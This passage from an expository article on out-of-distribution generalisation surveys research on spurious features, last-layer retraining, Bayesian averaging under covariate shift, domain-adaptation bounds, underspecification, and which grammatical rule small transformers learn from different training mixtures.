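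Fitting a new readout to the first network's features beat the best existing methods by around 10–15%. It usually came close to the second network and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it was about 5% behind. If the first network's features were unsuitable for the new domain, a new readout should have helped little, and the second network should have been much better. However, similar scores don't show that the two networks learned the same features.

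One objection is that a linear readout might fit almost anything if the representation is large enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by applying the same cheat to a network that had been pretrained but never trained on the benchmark. Its features did not ensure good performance, so training on photographs, art and cartoons had evidently made the features more useful for sketches too.

Cheating isn't an option for someone who has no labelled sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore proposed a method that tries to make the domains look alike to the readout. Suppose that the representations in domain e have average μ_e and covariance matrix Σ_e, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The method replaces each representation h with

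Σ_e^(−1/2) · (h − μ_e)

This step, called whitening, gives every domain an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. The method estimates an unseen domain's spread by averaging the spreads of the training domains. The unseen domain's average is harder to estimate, so the method chooses a readout whose output is unaffected by the training domains' averages.

On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, this improved accuracy by about 3 points in each of the four domains. Elsewhere the gains were mostly smaller, and in one domain accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.5%. These gains are far smaller than those from cheating. The features may be good enough, but finding the right readout without seeing the new domain is still hard.

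### Why the readout relies on a spurious feature

If the bird always determines the label, it is odd that training should give any weight to the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case in which it seems that training shouldn't. The label y is +1 or −1, the core feature always equals y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The data points then lie at the four corners of a square. As long as all four corners occur in the data, the maximum-margin boundary runs straight between the two classes and ignores the spurious feature, however strongly that feature correlates with the label.

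Real classes are less tidy, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two ways a linear classifier can then learn to use the spurious feature.

The first is called geometric skew. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the weights needed to do this grew with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only core features therefore needs large weights for the whole dataset but much smaller ones for just the few examples that break the correlation. The maximum-margin classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority and the core features for the exceptions.

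Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w_s is at least 0.6. Reversing the background of an example with a margin of 1 then lowers the margin by at least 2 × 0.6, to −0.2 or below. The classifier gets the example wrong, although the core features are unchanged and still determine the label. If r is close to 1, the upper limit on w_s is close to zero, so the classifier hardly uses the background.

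The second mechanism, statistical skew, arises because training stops long before it reaches the maximum-margin boundary. Return to the four corners and let p be 0.95. Starting from weights of zero, the first step of gradient descent pushes the core weight by an amount proportional to 1 and the spurious weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With an exponential loss, the spurious weight then levels off at

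½ · ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.5

The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. After 100 units of time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the spurious weight is still 37% of the core weight. After a million units, it is 11%. The classifier gets all four corners right at both times, but after 100 units it would fail if the spurious feature pointed the wrong way and was about three times as strong as in training.

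Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks, using data without geometric skew. They made two versions of each image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then copied the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. As with importance weights, extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary. But networks trained on the copied data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data.

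The scale of a feature also matters, because a maximum-margin readout favours directions in which the representation varies a lot (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*). If the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, a weight one-fifth as large has the same effect on the answer. Since the classifier minimises the sum of squared weights, using the background adds only 1/25 as much to that sum. Whitening removes this advantage, and Holstege and colleagues found that it made readouts more robust on standard benchmarks without their having to know what the spurious feature was. It also improved some existing methods, including Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining.

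All three explanations take the features as given and show how a readout can misuse them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* whether ordinary training produces the core feature in the first place. They analysed a small convolutional network whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. In their main example, the core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the spurious one 85% of the time on average. At the start of training, the push towards each feature is proportional to the fraction of the time it agrees with the label minus the fraction it disagrees, which is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.7 for the spurious one.

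Chen and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the network learns both features at once, but the spurious one grows more at every training step. The simplest version of the theorem covers networks without the usual non-linearity, and they treat non-linear networks separately. The result explains how a network can fail after a shift and still contain a core feature that a new readout can use.

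But it also suggests that this might not work if the core feature is only weakly related to the label or training is short, because the network may barely have learned the feature when training ends. A common method of training for OOD accuracy penalises features whose relation to the label varies between environments. Chen and colleagues found that this method did not make up for the poorly learned core feature. It mostly reused features the network had already learned during ordinary training, so its success depended on how long that training had lasted.

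### Where the Waterbirds features came from

The networks in the Waterbirds experiments had already trained on ImageNet before they saw a single Waterbirds picture. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this mattered. In every row of this table, they retrained the last layer on balanced data:

| How the features were trained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the skewed dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
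| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The skewed dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

ImageNet features alone were nearly enough for Waterbirds, while features learned from Waterbirds alone were poor. The experiment with grey backgrounds therefore says less than it seems to about what skewed data can teach a network. It mainly shows that further training on skewed data left useful bird features in place. (Whether fine-tuning can damage such features is part of the later question about narrow fine-tuning.)

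CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds for Kirichenko and colleagues' claim, because features learned from its skewed photographs alone did almost as well as features that also had ImageNet training. The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets to the small size of Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training pictures. Hair colour is presumably also easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a crow.

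Another of their experiments used no pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, a probe could recover the bottom half from the representation almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. Exceptions in only 1% or 5% of the images were enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

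When the halves always matched, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, because the networks used only the digit at the top. Probes still recovered the 7s and 9s and the clothes well, but did poorly on the cars and trucks.

Even the successful probes need a control, because features that distinguish 0 from 1 might also help distinguish other shapes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a new readout for the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the cars and trucks. When the correlation was perfect, networks trained on the whole images did clearly better than this only for the 7s and 9s, at about 99%. For the clothes and vehicles they did no better than the networks trained only on digits, so in those two cases there is little evidence that training on the whole images taught the networks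 anything about the core feature.

This makes sense, because if a network can label every training image by its top half, training does little to make it learn the bottom half. How much it still learns about the bottom half seems to vary with the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on digits whose colour perfectly matched their class, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%, so the features learned with it were useful but noticeably worse.

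Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case in which retraining the last layer was clearly not enough. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet went by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. Most of the increase therefore required different features, or at least features that a linear last layer could use more easily.

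### Skin lesions and mixed neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore use the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some of the malignant images.

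| | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained model detected many more of the cancers but misclassified more of the harmless lesions without patches, which became the worst group. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

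After retraining, the network was more accurate on lesions with patches than on those without, in both classes. If it had stopped using the patches, they should have made little difference. If it had treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion, they should have lowered its accuracy on malignant ones. Perhaps the pasted patches look different from the real ones, and the new readout learned to associate real patches with benign lesions and pasted patches with malignant ones, in which case the balanced data introduced a new spurious feature.

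Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the last representation. Some responded mainly to the lesion and others mainly to the patch, and retraining could keep the lesion neurons and switch off the patch neurons. But some neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when a patch was present. A readout has only one weight for each neuron, so it can't keep one of these responses and drop the other unless other neurons cancel the unwanted part. The new readout gave some of these mixed neurons large weights.

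The evidence about neurons consists of examples based on maps of which parts of an image activate a neuron, and Le and colleagues accept that these maps may be inaccurate. The examples still illustrate how a representation can contain the core feature in a form that the last layer can't cleanly separate.

### Moving the representations back

The shifts discussed so far mostly change which features occur together. Blur, fog and noise instead change the activations that the same object produces. A readout may then fail because the representations have moved, even if they are still arranged in much the same way.

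Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, examined this in vision transformers, another common type of image network. They compared the representation of each clean image with that of its corrupted version and split the difference into parts:

corrupted = clean + shift shared by all images + shift shared by the class + remainder

They measured the similarity between clean and corrupted representations by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For images with heavy random noise, the average cosine was −0.44. Subtracting the shift shared by all images raised it to 0.51, and also subtracting the class's shift raised it only to 0.64. Much of the change in direction was therefore common to every image.

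Someone using the network won't have the clean versions, so they have to estimate the shared shift. Murphy and colleagues subtract the average representation of the corrupted images, assuming that the representations of clean images average about zero. This worked almost as well, with a cosine of 0.49. The method requires no labels or further training.

Re-centring can also be written as a change to the readout. If the readout computes W·h + b from a representation h, and m is the average of the corrupted representations, then

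W·(h − m) + b = W·h + (b − W·m)

Re-centring changes only the constant added to each class's score. The features and the weights W stay the same, so any accuracy that re-centring recovers must have been available in the original features.

On ImageNet-C, re-centring raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. The gain was largest for images with altered contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%, while for fog the gain was 5.4 points. Estimating the shift from images of a single class improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by over 3%, which is good evidence that the classes share the same shift.

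For most other corruptions, the gains were small. With random noise, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 57.7%, despite the large improvement in the cosine. A shift that adds about the same amount to every class's score changes the representation without changing the answer, so the cosine is a poor measure of the harm a shift does. With glass blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass would, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 37.9%. The blur may have removed information the network needs, or it may have moved different images in different directions, which no single correction could undo.

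## The view that training leaves behaviour on new kinds of input undetermined

Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the network's answers to the training examples. Some weights don't, because the part of the input they respond to never varies in those examples. These weights keep their initial values, which does no harm until the network receives inputs in which that part varies.

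On this view, many failures after a shift come from weights that training left undetermined. These weights reflect nothing in the data, unlike a network's reliance on the background in Waterbirds, which reflects a real pattern in its training pictures.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose that a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that the right answer is always y = x₁, and that x₂ is 0 in every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input:

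change in w₁ = −η · (answer − y) · x₁

change in w₂ = −η · (answer − y) · x₂ = 0

Here η is the learning rate. If w₂ starts at 0.8, it stays there while w₁ moves to 1. The network's output is then correct for every training example and every new example from the same distribution. But for the input (1, 1), the output is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the correct output is 1.

This is a covariate shift, and the model is well-specified, because w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would give the right output for every input. Shimodaira's result doesn't guarantee that the network learns these weights, since every value of w₂ fits the training data equally well. If x₂ had varied in training, w₂ would have gone to 0, and the resulting network would have been different.

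Weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, removes this error by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by 0.1% per step, w₂ falls to about 0.3 after 1,000 steps and 0.005 after 5,000. The answer for (1, 1) is then very close to 1. (The penalty also holds w₁ slightly below 1.)

But weight decay would do the same to w₂ if the true rule were y = x₁ + x₂, because the training data would be identical. The network would then output 1 for the input (1, 1), when the correct output is 2.

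Training can also leave the weights undetermined when x₂ is not always zero. If x₂ always equals x₁ in training, as when the background always matches the bird, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data. Weight decay splits the total evenly, so the network outputs 0.5 for the input (1, 0), where the rule y = x₁ gives 1. Regularisation makes the output on new inputs predictable, but that output is right only if the new variation is irrelevant.

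### Black pixels and Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian neural network seems well suited to this problem. It doesn't settle on one set of weights but averages the answers of many sets, drawn from the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) · P(training labels given w)

The prior is a distribution over weights chosen before training, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. If several sets of weights fit the training data but give different outputs on other inputs, the average includes all of them.

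Drawing weights from the true posterior of a modern network takes so much computation that most researchers use approximations. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is guaranteed to sample from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread this work over 512 specialised chips. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave better results than standard training on ordinary test data but did surprisingly badly under distribution shift.

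Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared Bayesian averaging with using the single set of weights at which the posterior is highest. With a normal prior, finding that set amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test pictures. On heavily pixelated pictures, in which a person could still easily recognise the objects, averaging was 44% accurate and the single set of weights was 69% accurate.

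The simplest case of the problem occurs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it have no effect on any training answer. Let v be one of these weights and u all the others. If the prior treats v as independent of u, then:

posterior(u, v) ∝ [prior(u) · P(training labels given u)] · prior(v)

The posterior for v is the same as its prior, however many digits are in the training set. The single regularised solution sets v to 0, where the prior is highest, and so ignores the corner pixel even if noise lights it up. Each network in the Bayesian average multiplies the pixel by a random weight. Izmailov and colleagues showed that, under some further conditions, a bright enough pixel can determine which digit a sampled network chooses, regardless of the rest of the image.

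They then extended the result to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images. The matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution, just as v does. In a convolutional network, whose first layer processes small patches of the image, the sum must be constant across all patches.

This helps explain which corruptions do the most damage. Moving a digit sideways produces much the same patches in different places, and convolutional Bayesian networks handle this well. Random noise produces patches unlike any in the training set. In a fully connected network, noise reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 43.2% with Bayesian averaging, and from 98.5% to 70.6% with the single solution.

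To test the explanation more directly, Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training digits varied least. The single solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, the two methods were about equally robust.

The same explanation implies that Bayesian averaging should do badly with very little training data, even without a shift, because more directions will be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, Bayesian averaging scored 53.4%, while the single solution scored 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90%.

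### Why the random weights don't average out

The leftover weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so in a linear model their effects cancel when averaged across models. Suppose that w₁ is 1 and that w₂ is equally likely to be +2 or −2. For the input (1, 1), half the models output 3 and half output −1, which averages to the correct answer, 1. As x₂ grows, the models' outputs differ more, but their average stays correct.

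Most networks, however, pass each sum through a non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The two answers then become 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The ReLU has cut off the negative error that would have balanced the positive one. Later layers in a deep network process these distorted values further.

A deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained separately in the ordinary way, largely avoids the problem. Each network is approximately a regularised solution, so the weights that the training data don't determine stay near zero. In these experiments, ensembles beat full Bayesian averaging on most corruptions, even though the Bayesian average represents uncertainty about the weights more faithfully.

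Networks trained in the ordinary way were fairly robust even without weight decay, because their starting weights are usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues made the starting weights larger, accuracy fell on most corruptions of MNIST, as one would expect from the two-input example.

Their remedy was to change the prior on the first layer, so that a weight can vary only as much as the data do. In each direction, the new prior has variance

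α · (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive constant. If the inputs never vary in some direction, the weights in that direction stay close to zero. For a convolutional network tested on noisy digits, this raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%.

The first prior did little to help that network with fog or increased brightness. These changes raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. A second prior, which kept those sums small, helped with both.

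Neither prior can handle every shift. When the researchers added ten pixels to each training digit that identified its class, then removed them at test time, the first prior made no real difference to the convolutional network and lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The added pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. The prior protects against variation that was absent from the training set, so it doesn't help when a shift removes variation the network was trained on.

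Another approach changes neither the prior nor the training. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) applied ShiftMatch to the CIFAR-10 networks already sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. ShiftMatch also works on non-Bayesian networks, and on ImageNet it did better than test-time batch normalisation, which re-centres and rescales a network's activations using the test images.

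### How bad can it get?

These experiments show that a shift can do a lot of damage, but not how much damage to expect. A well-known theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gives an upper limit. For any classifier h in a family H, such as all the settings of one network's weights:

test error(h) ≤ training-distribution error(h) + D + λ

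The first term is h's error rate on inputs from the training distribution.

D measures how far the input distributions differ, as far as classifiers in H are concerned. Take two classifiers from H and find how often they disagree on inputs from the training distribution, then how often they disagree on inputs from the test distribution. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair in H. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)

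λ is the error of the best joint predictor, h*. This is the classifier in H with the lowest total error on the two distributions, and λ is that total. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both, and training on one can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the other.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on training inputs, which is at most the sum of their errors on those inputs.

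The two-input example shows how loose it can be. Let the label be "positive" when x₁ is above 0, and let the network answer "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0. As before, x₂ is always 0 in training. At test time, the inputs are spread evenly in every direction around the origin.

The training error is 0 for any positive w₁, and λ is 0 because the classifier with w₂ = 0 is always right. But D is 1, its maximum, because the weights (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1) agree on every training input and disagree on almost every test input, and their disagreement on test inputs approaches 100% as w₁ shrinks. The bound therefore allows a test error of up to 100%. The network with weights (1, 0.8) has a test error of about 21%, and weight decay brings this close to 0.

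D depends on the most extreme pair of classifiers in the family, regardless of which classifier training produces. A large network can represent pairs that agree on the training distribution and disagree almost everywhere else, so D will often be close to 1 even if training would never produce them. The bound therefore allows a large drop in accuracy but does not predict one. It is more informative when D and λ are both small, because it then rules out a large drop.

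Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate D from unlabelled inputs. The estimate adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the family is. If the VC dimension is as large as the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term alone exceeds 4, while no error rate can exceed 1. λ also depends on the test labels, which the user usually lacks.

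### When a mismatch helps

A theory that predicts the size of a drop in performance has to consider the function that training is likely to produce. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, developed such a theory for kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example, as measured by a function called a kernel. Extremely wide networks trained in a certain way behave like kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the network's architecture.

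The theory splits the true function into a sum of simpler patterns. With P training examples, the share of a pattern that the model learns on average is

P · η / (P · η + κ)

Here η measures how strongly the kernel and the training inputs together express the pattern, and κ is calculated from P, the values of η and the amount of regularisation. If P · η is nine times κ, the model learns 90% of the pattern. If η is 0, the model learns none of the pattern, however many examples it has.

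A shift in the test inputs changes how much the unlearned remainders matter. Without noise in the labels, the average squared error is

error after the shift = error without the shift + rᵀ(O − cI)r

The vector r lists the unlearned part of each pattern. Each entry of the overlap matrix O is the product of two patterns, averaged over the test inputs. I is the identity matrix. Without a shift, O equals I and the number c equals 1, so the extra term is zero.

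The extra term can also be negative, in which case the model does better on the shifted inputs than on inputs like its training examples. This happens when the test inputs contain mainly patterns that the model has learned well. In linear regression with inputs centred on zero, for example, the error is proportional to the variance of the test inputs. Moving the test inputs closer to zero reduces the error because a wrong slope affects predictions less near zero.

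Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9. They kept the training distribution fixed and used the formula to find test distributions that would lower or raise the error. The errors of networks with three layers of 2,000 neurons closely matched the predictions in both cases.

They also fixed the test distribution and looked for the best training distribution. With 30 training examples, choosing typical 8s and 9s more often than they occurred in the test set gave better results. But a distribution chosen for a small training set could be worse than the original one when the training set was larger.

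A simulation of linear regression shows why. The true function depended on 60 input directions, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 training examples, training on inputs that varied only in those 40 directions worked better, because the model had less to learn. With more examples it worked worse, because these inputs contained no information about the other 20 directions. The model gave those directions a weight of zero, which is the same mistake that weight decay causes in the two-input example when the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂.

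The theory gives much more precise predictions than Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but for a narrower range of networks. Its derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although its predictions closely match the experiments. The kernel stays fixed during training, which is a more serious limitation for the question of what networks learn. The theory describes how a network combines the features it started with, so it can't show whether different training inputs would have produced different features.

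These results also don't show that a mismatch between training and test data is ever necessary, because a better learning method might have done as well with matched data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) rules out that possibility for some artificial problems, assuming that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

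The problems involve functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Each function has a secret key, also n bits long. Anyone who has the key can compute the function easily, but to anyone else its outputs look random. Pérez-Guijarro changed each function on n special inputs so that each input reveals one bit of the key.

If the test inputs are spread evenly over all strings, the special ones are very rare, making up about one input in 10²⁸ when n is 100. Training on the test distribution therefore almost never reveals any of the key, and no efficient learner can do much better than guessing. Training only on the special inputs reveals the whole key, so the learner can then answer correctly on the test distribution.

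With unlimited computing time, a learner could learn the function from a reasonable number of examples from the test distribution by searching through the possible keys. So the ordinary examples contain enough information to determine the function, but no efficient method can extract it. Pérez-Guijarro accepts that the construction relies on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

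### Equally accurate networks that differ after a shift

The theory above leaves open how much real networks vary when training does not fully determine their behaviour. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

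One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person is infectious, D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D = 10, or 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first, compared with about 5% in the second. Which version a fitting procedure returns can depend on its starting value of D.

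D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The first row of this table gives the results. The second row is for 30 copies of a larger network that was pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. These copies differed only in how they were fine-tuned. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across copies, in percentage points.

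| | Ordinary images | Heavily pixelated | Heavily altered contrast | Heavily altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 60.7% (0.3) |
| Larger pretrained network | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNets varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The larger network was much more accurate after every shift, but the copies still differed from one another.

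These results are often overstated as evidence that behaviour after a shift is arbitrary. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4. Most of the drop was therefore common to all 50 networks, and the random seed can't explain it.

Networks with similar scores can still give different answers. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the ResNets' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. On average, any two of them gave different answers to 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected, because the networks were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet and each picture has many possible wrong answers.

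The differences could matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. For two of the copies, the relation between the predicted and actual risk of disease was almost the same on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A hospital comparing the two on familiar cameras would have had no warning. (Seeds can also affect which grammar rule a language model learns, as discussed under the view that the training mixture decides which rule is learned.)

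They also analysed a simplified network in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two copies with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary test data. But for either copy, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. Which copy a given shift harms depends entirely on their random first layers.

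### Networks that agree and are wrong

If training leaves the answers to new inputs undetermined, separately trained networks should disagree on those inputs, and their disagreement could serve as a warning. This is a common reason for using ensembles. But Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that the members of an ensemble can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

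One of their tasks was to learn the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances beyond the training data, an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, but the disagreement between its members was only 9% of that. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each, so beyond the last boundary it continues in a straight line. If the members have learned similar slopes at the edge of the data, they continue in similar directions, even though the true function curves away.

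The architecture largely determines the answers here, even though the training data don't. Copies trained from different random seeds share the same architecture, so comparing them can underestimate how much the data leave undetermined. The shared architecture could also explain why most of the drop on pixelated images was common to all 50 ResNets, though D'Amour and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

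Rocha and colleagues' other task shows that an input can be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. The function was sin(x² + y²), and the training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, so x² + y² ranged from 1 to 4.84. At a distance of about 2.83, x² + y² is 8. But sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so sin(8) equals sin(1.72), and 1.72 is within the training range.

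The test points lay between 2.2 and 4 units from the origin. Someone who knows that the function repeats in this way can work out the answers to 56.3% of them from the training data. The ensemble did no better on these points than on the rest. Its error on them was 4.43, and the disagreement among its members was 23% of that error. These points were also further from the training data on average than the others, so a method that flags distant inputs as unreliable tended to flag the points whose answers could be worked out.

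A program that searched for a formula using a fixed list of mathematical operations recovered sin(x² + y²) from the same data and was almost exactly right on those points. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function from the list, the program returned a wrong formula.

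## The view that the training mixture decides which rule is learned

D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed. Other researchers have changed the mixture of training examples while keeping the architecture and training method the same. Their results support the view that when several rules fit the training data equally well, the mixture determines which one a network learns. On this view, even a modest change in the mixture can lead the network to learn a different rule.

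### Two rules for forming a question

To turn an English statement into a yes/no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" There are two rules that give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

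| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | "doesn't" | "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" |
| Hierarchical | "does" | "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" |

Only the hierarchical rule gives correct English. The rules give different results because "who doesn't sing" comes between the main subject and its verb, a structure linguists call centre-embedded. The first unicorn sentence is right-branching because its extra clause comes at the end.

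In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to form questions. The two rules gave the same answer for every question in the training set and the in-distribution test set, but different answers for every question in the OOD test set. A network that follows the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100% on both tests, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the OOD test.

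In a second training task, the network only had to repeat a statement. Repeating a centre-embedded statement doesn't reveal which auxiliary to move in a question, so the researchers could include such statements without giving away the answer. They made three training sets with the same questions. One had no statements to copy, one had only right-branching statements, and one had only centre-embedded ones. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each set.

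All the networks scored 100% on the in-distribution test. When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on data that included these statements strongly favoured that rule.

Qin and colleagues' explanation is that the networks learn to predict every word of the training text, including the statements. In a right-branching sentence, the nearest words are usually enough to predict the form of a verb. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, so the network has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject. It can then use this information to form questions. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the networks' answers. A network that follows the linear rule might still represent the sentence's structure without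 using it to form questions.

When all the statements were right-branching, the networks' accuracy on the OOD questions was about 25%, close to guessing, so they hadn't necessarily learned the linear rule either. When 1% of the statements were centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%, so the networks were applying the linear rule consistently. A network seems to need to see some centre-embedded sentences before it can apply either rule to them. Networks trained without them may therefore fail partly because the test sentences are unfamiliar.

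At the other extreme, replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. This changed 500 of the 100,000 training sentences, and none of the 500 was a question.

### Verbs and nearby nouns

Qin and colleagues found a similar effect in a task that required no copying. The network had to put a past-tense sentence such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, which gives "smile", while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject, which gives "smiles". In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so the two rules gave the same answer.

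The researchers varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. All the networks again had perfect in-distribution accuracy. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most networks scored below chance on OOD sentences like the one about the zebra, which suggests that they followed the linear rule. They scored around chance on centre-embedded OOD sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most networks began to succeed on both kinds.

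The zebra sentence counts as right-branching here, so the networks became better at this kind of sentence with fewer examples of it. So accuracy after a shift can depend less on the number of similar training examples than on what the network must learn to handle the other examples.

### Networks that switch between rules

For the question task, Qin and colleagues also trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements. They tested each network every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability as the average change in OOD accuracy between consecutive tests.

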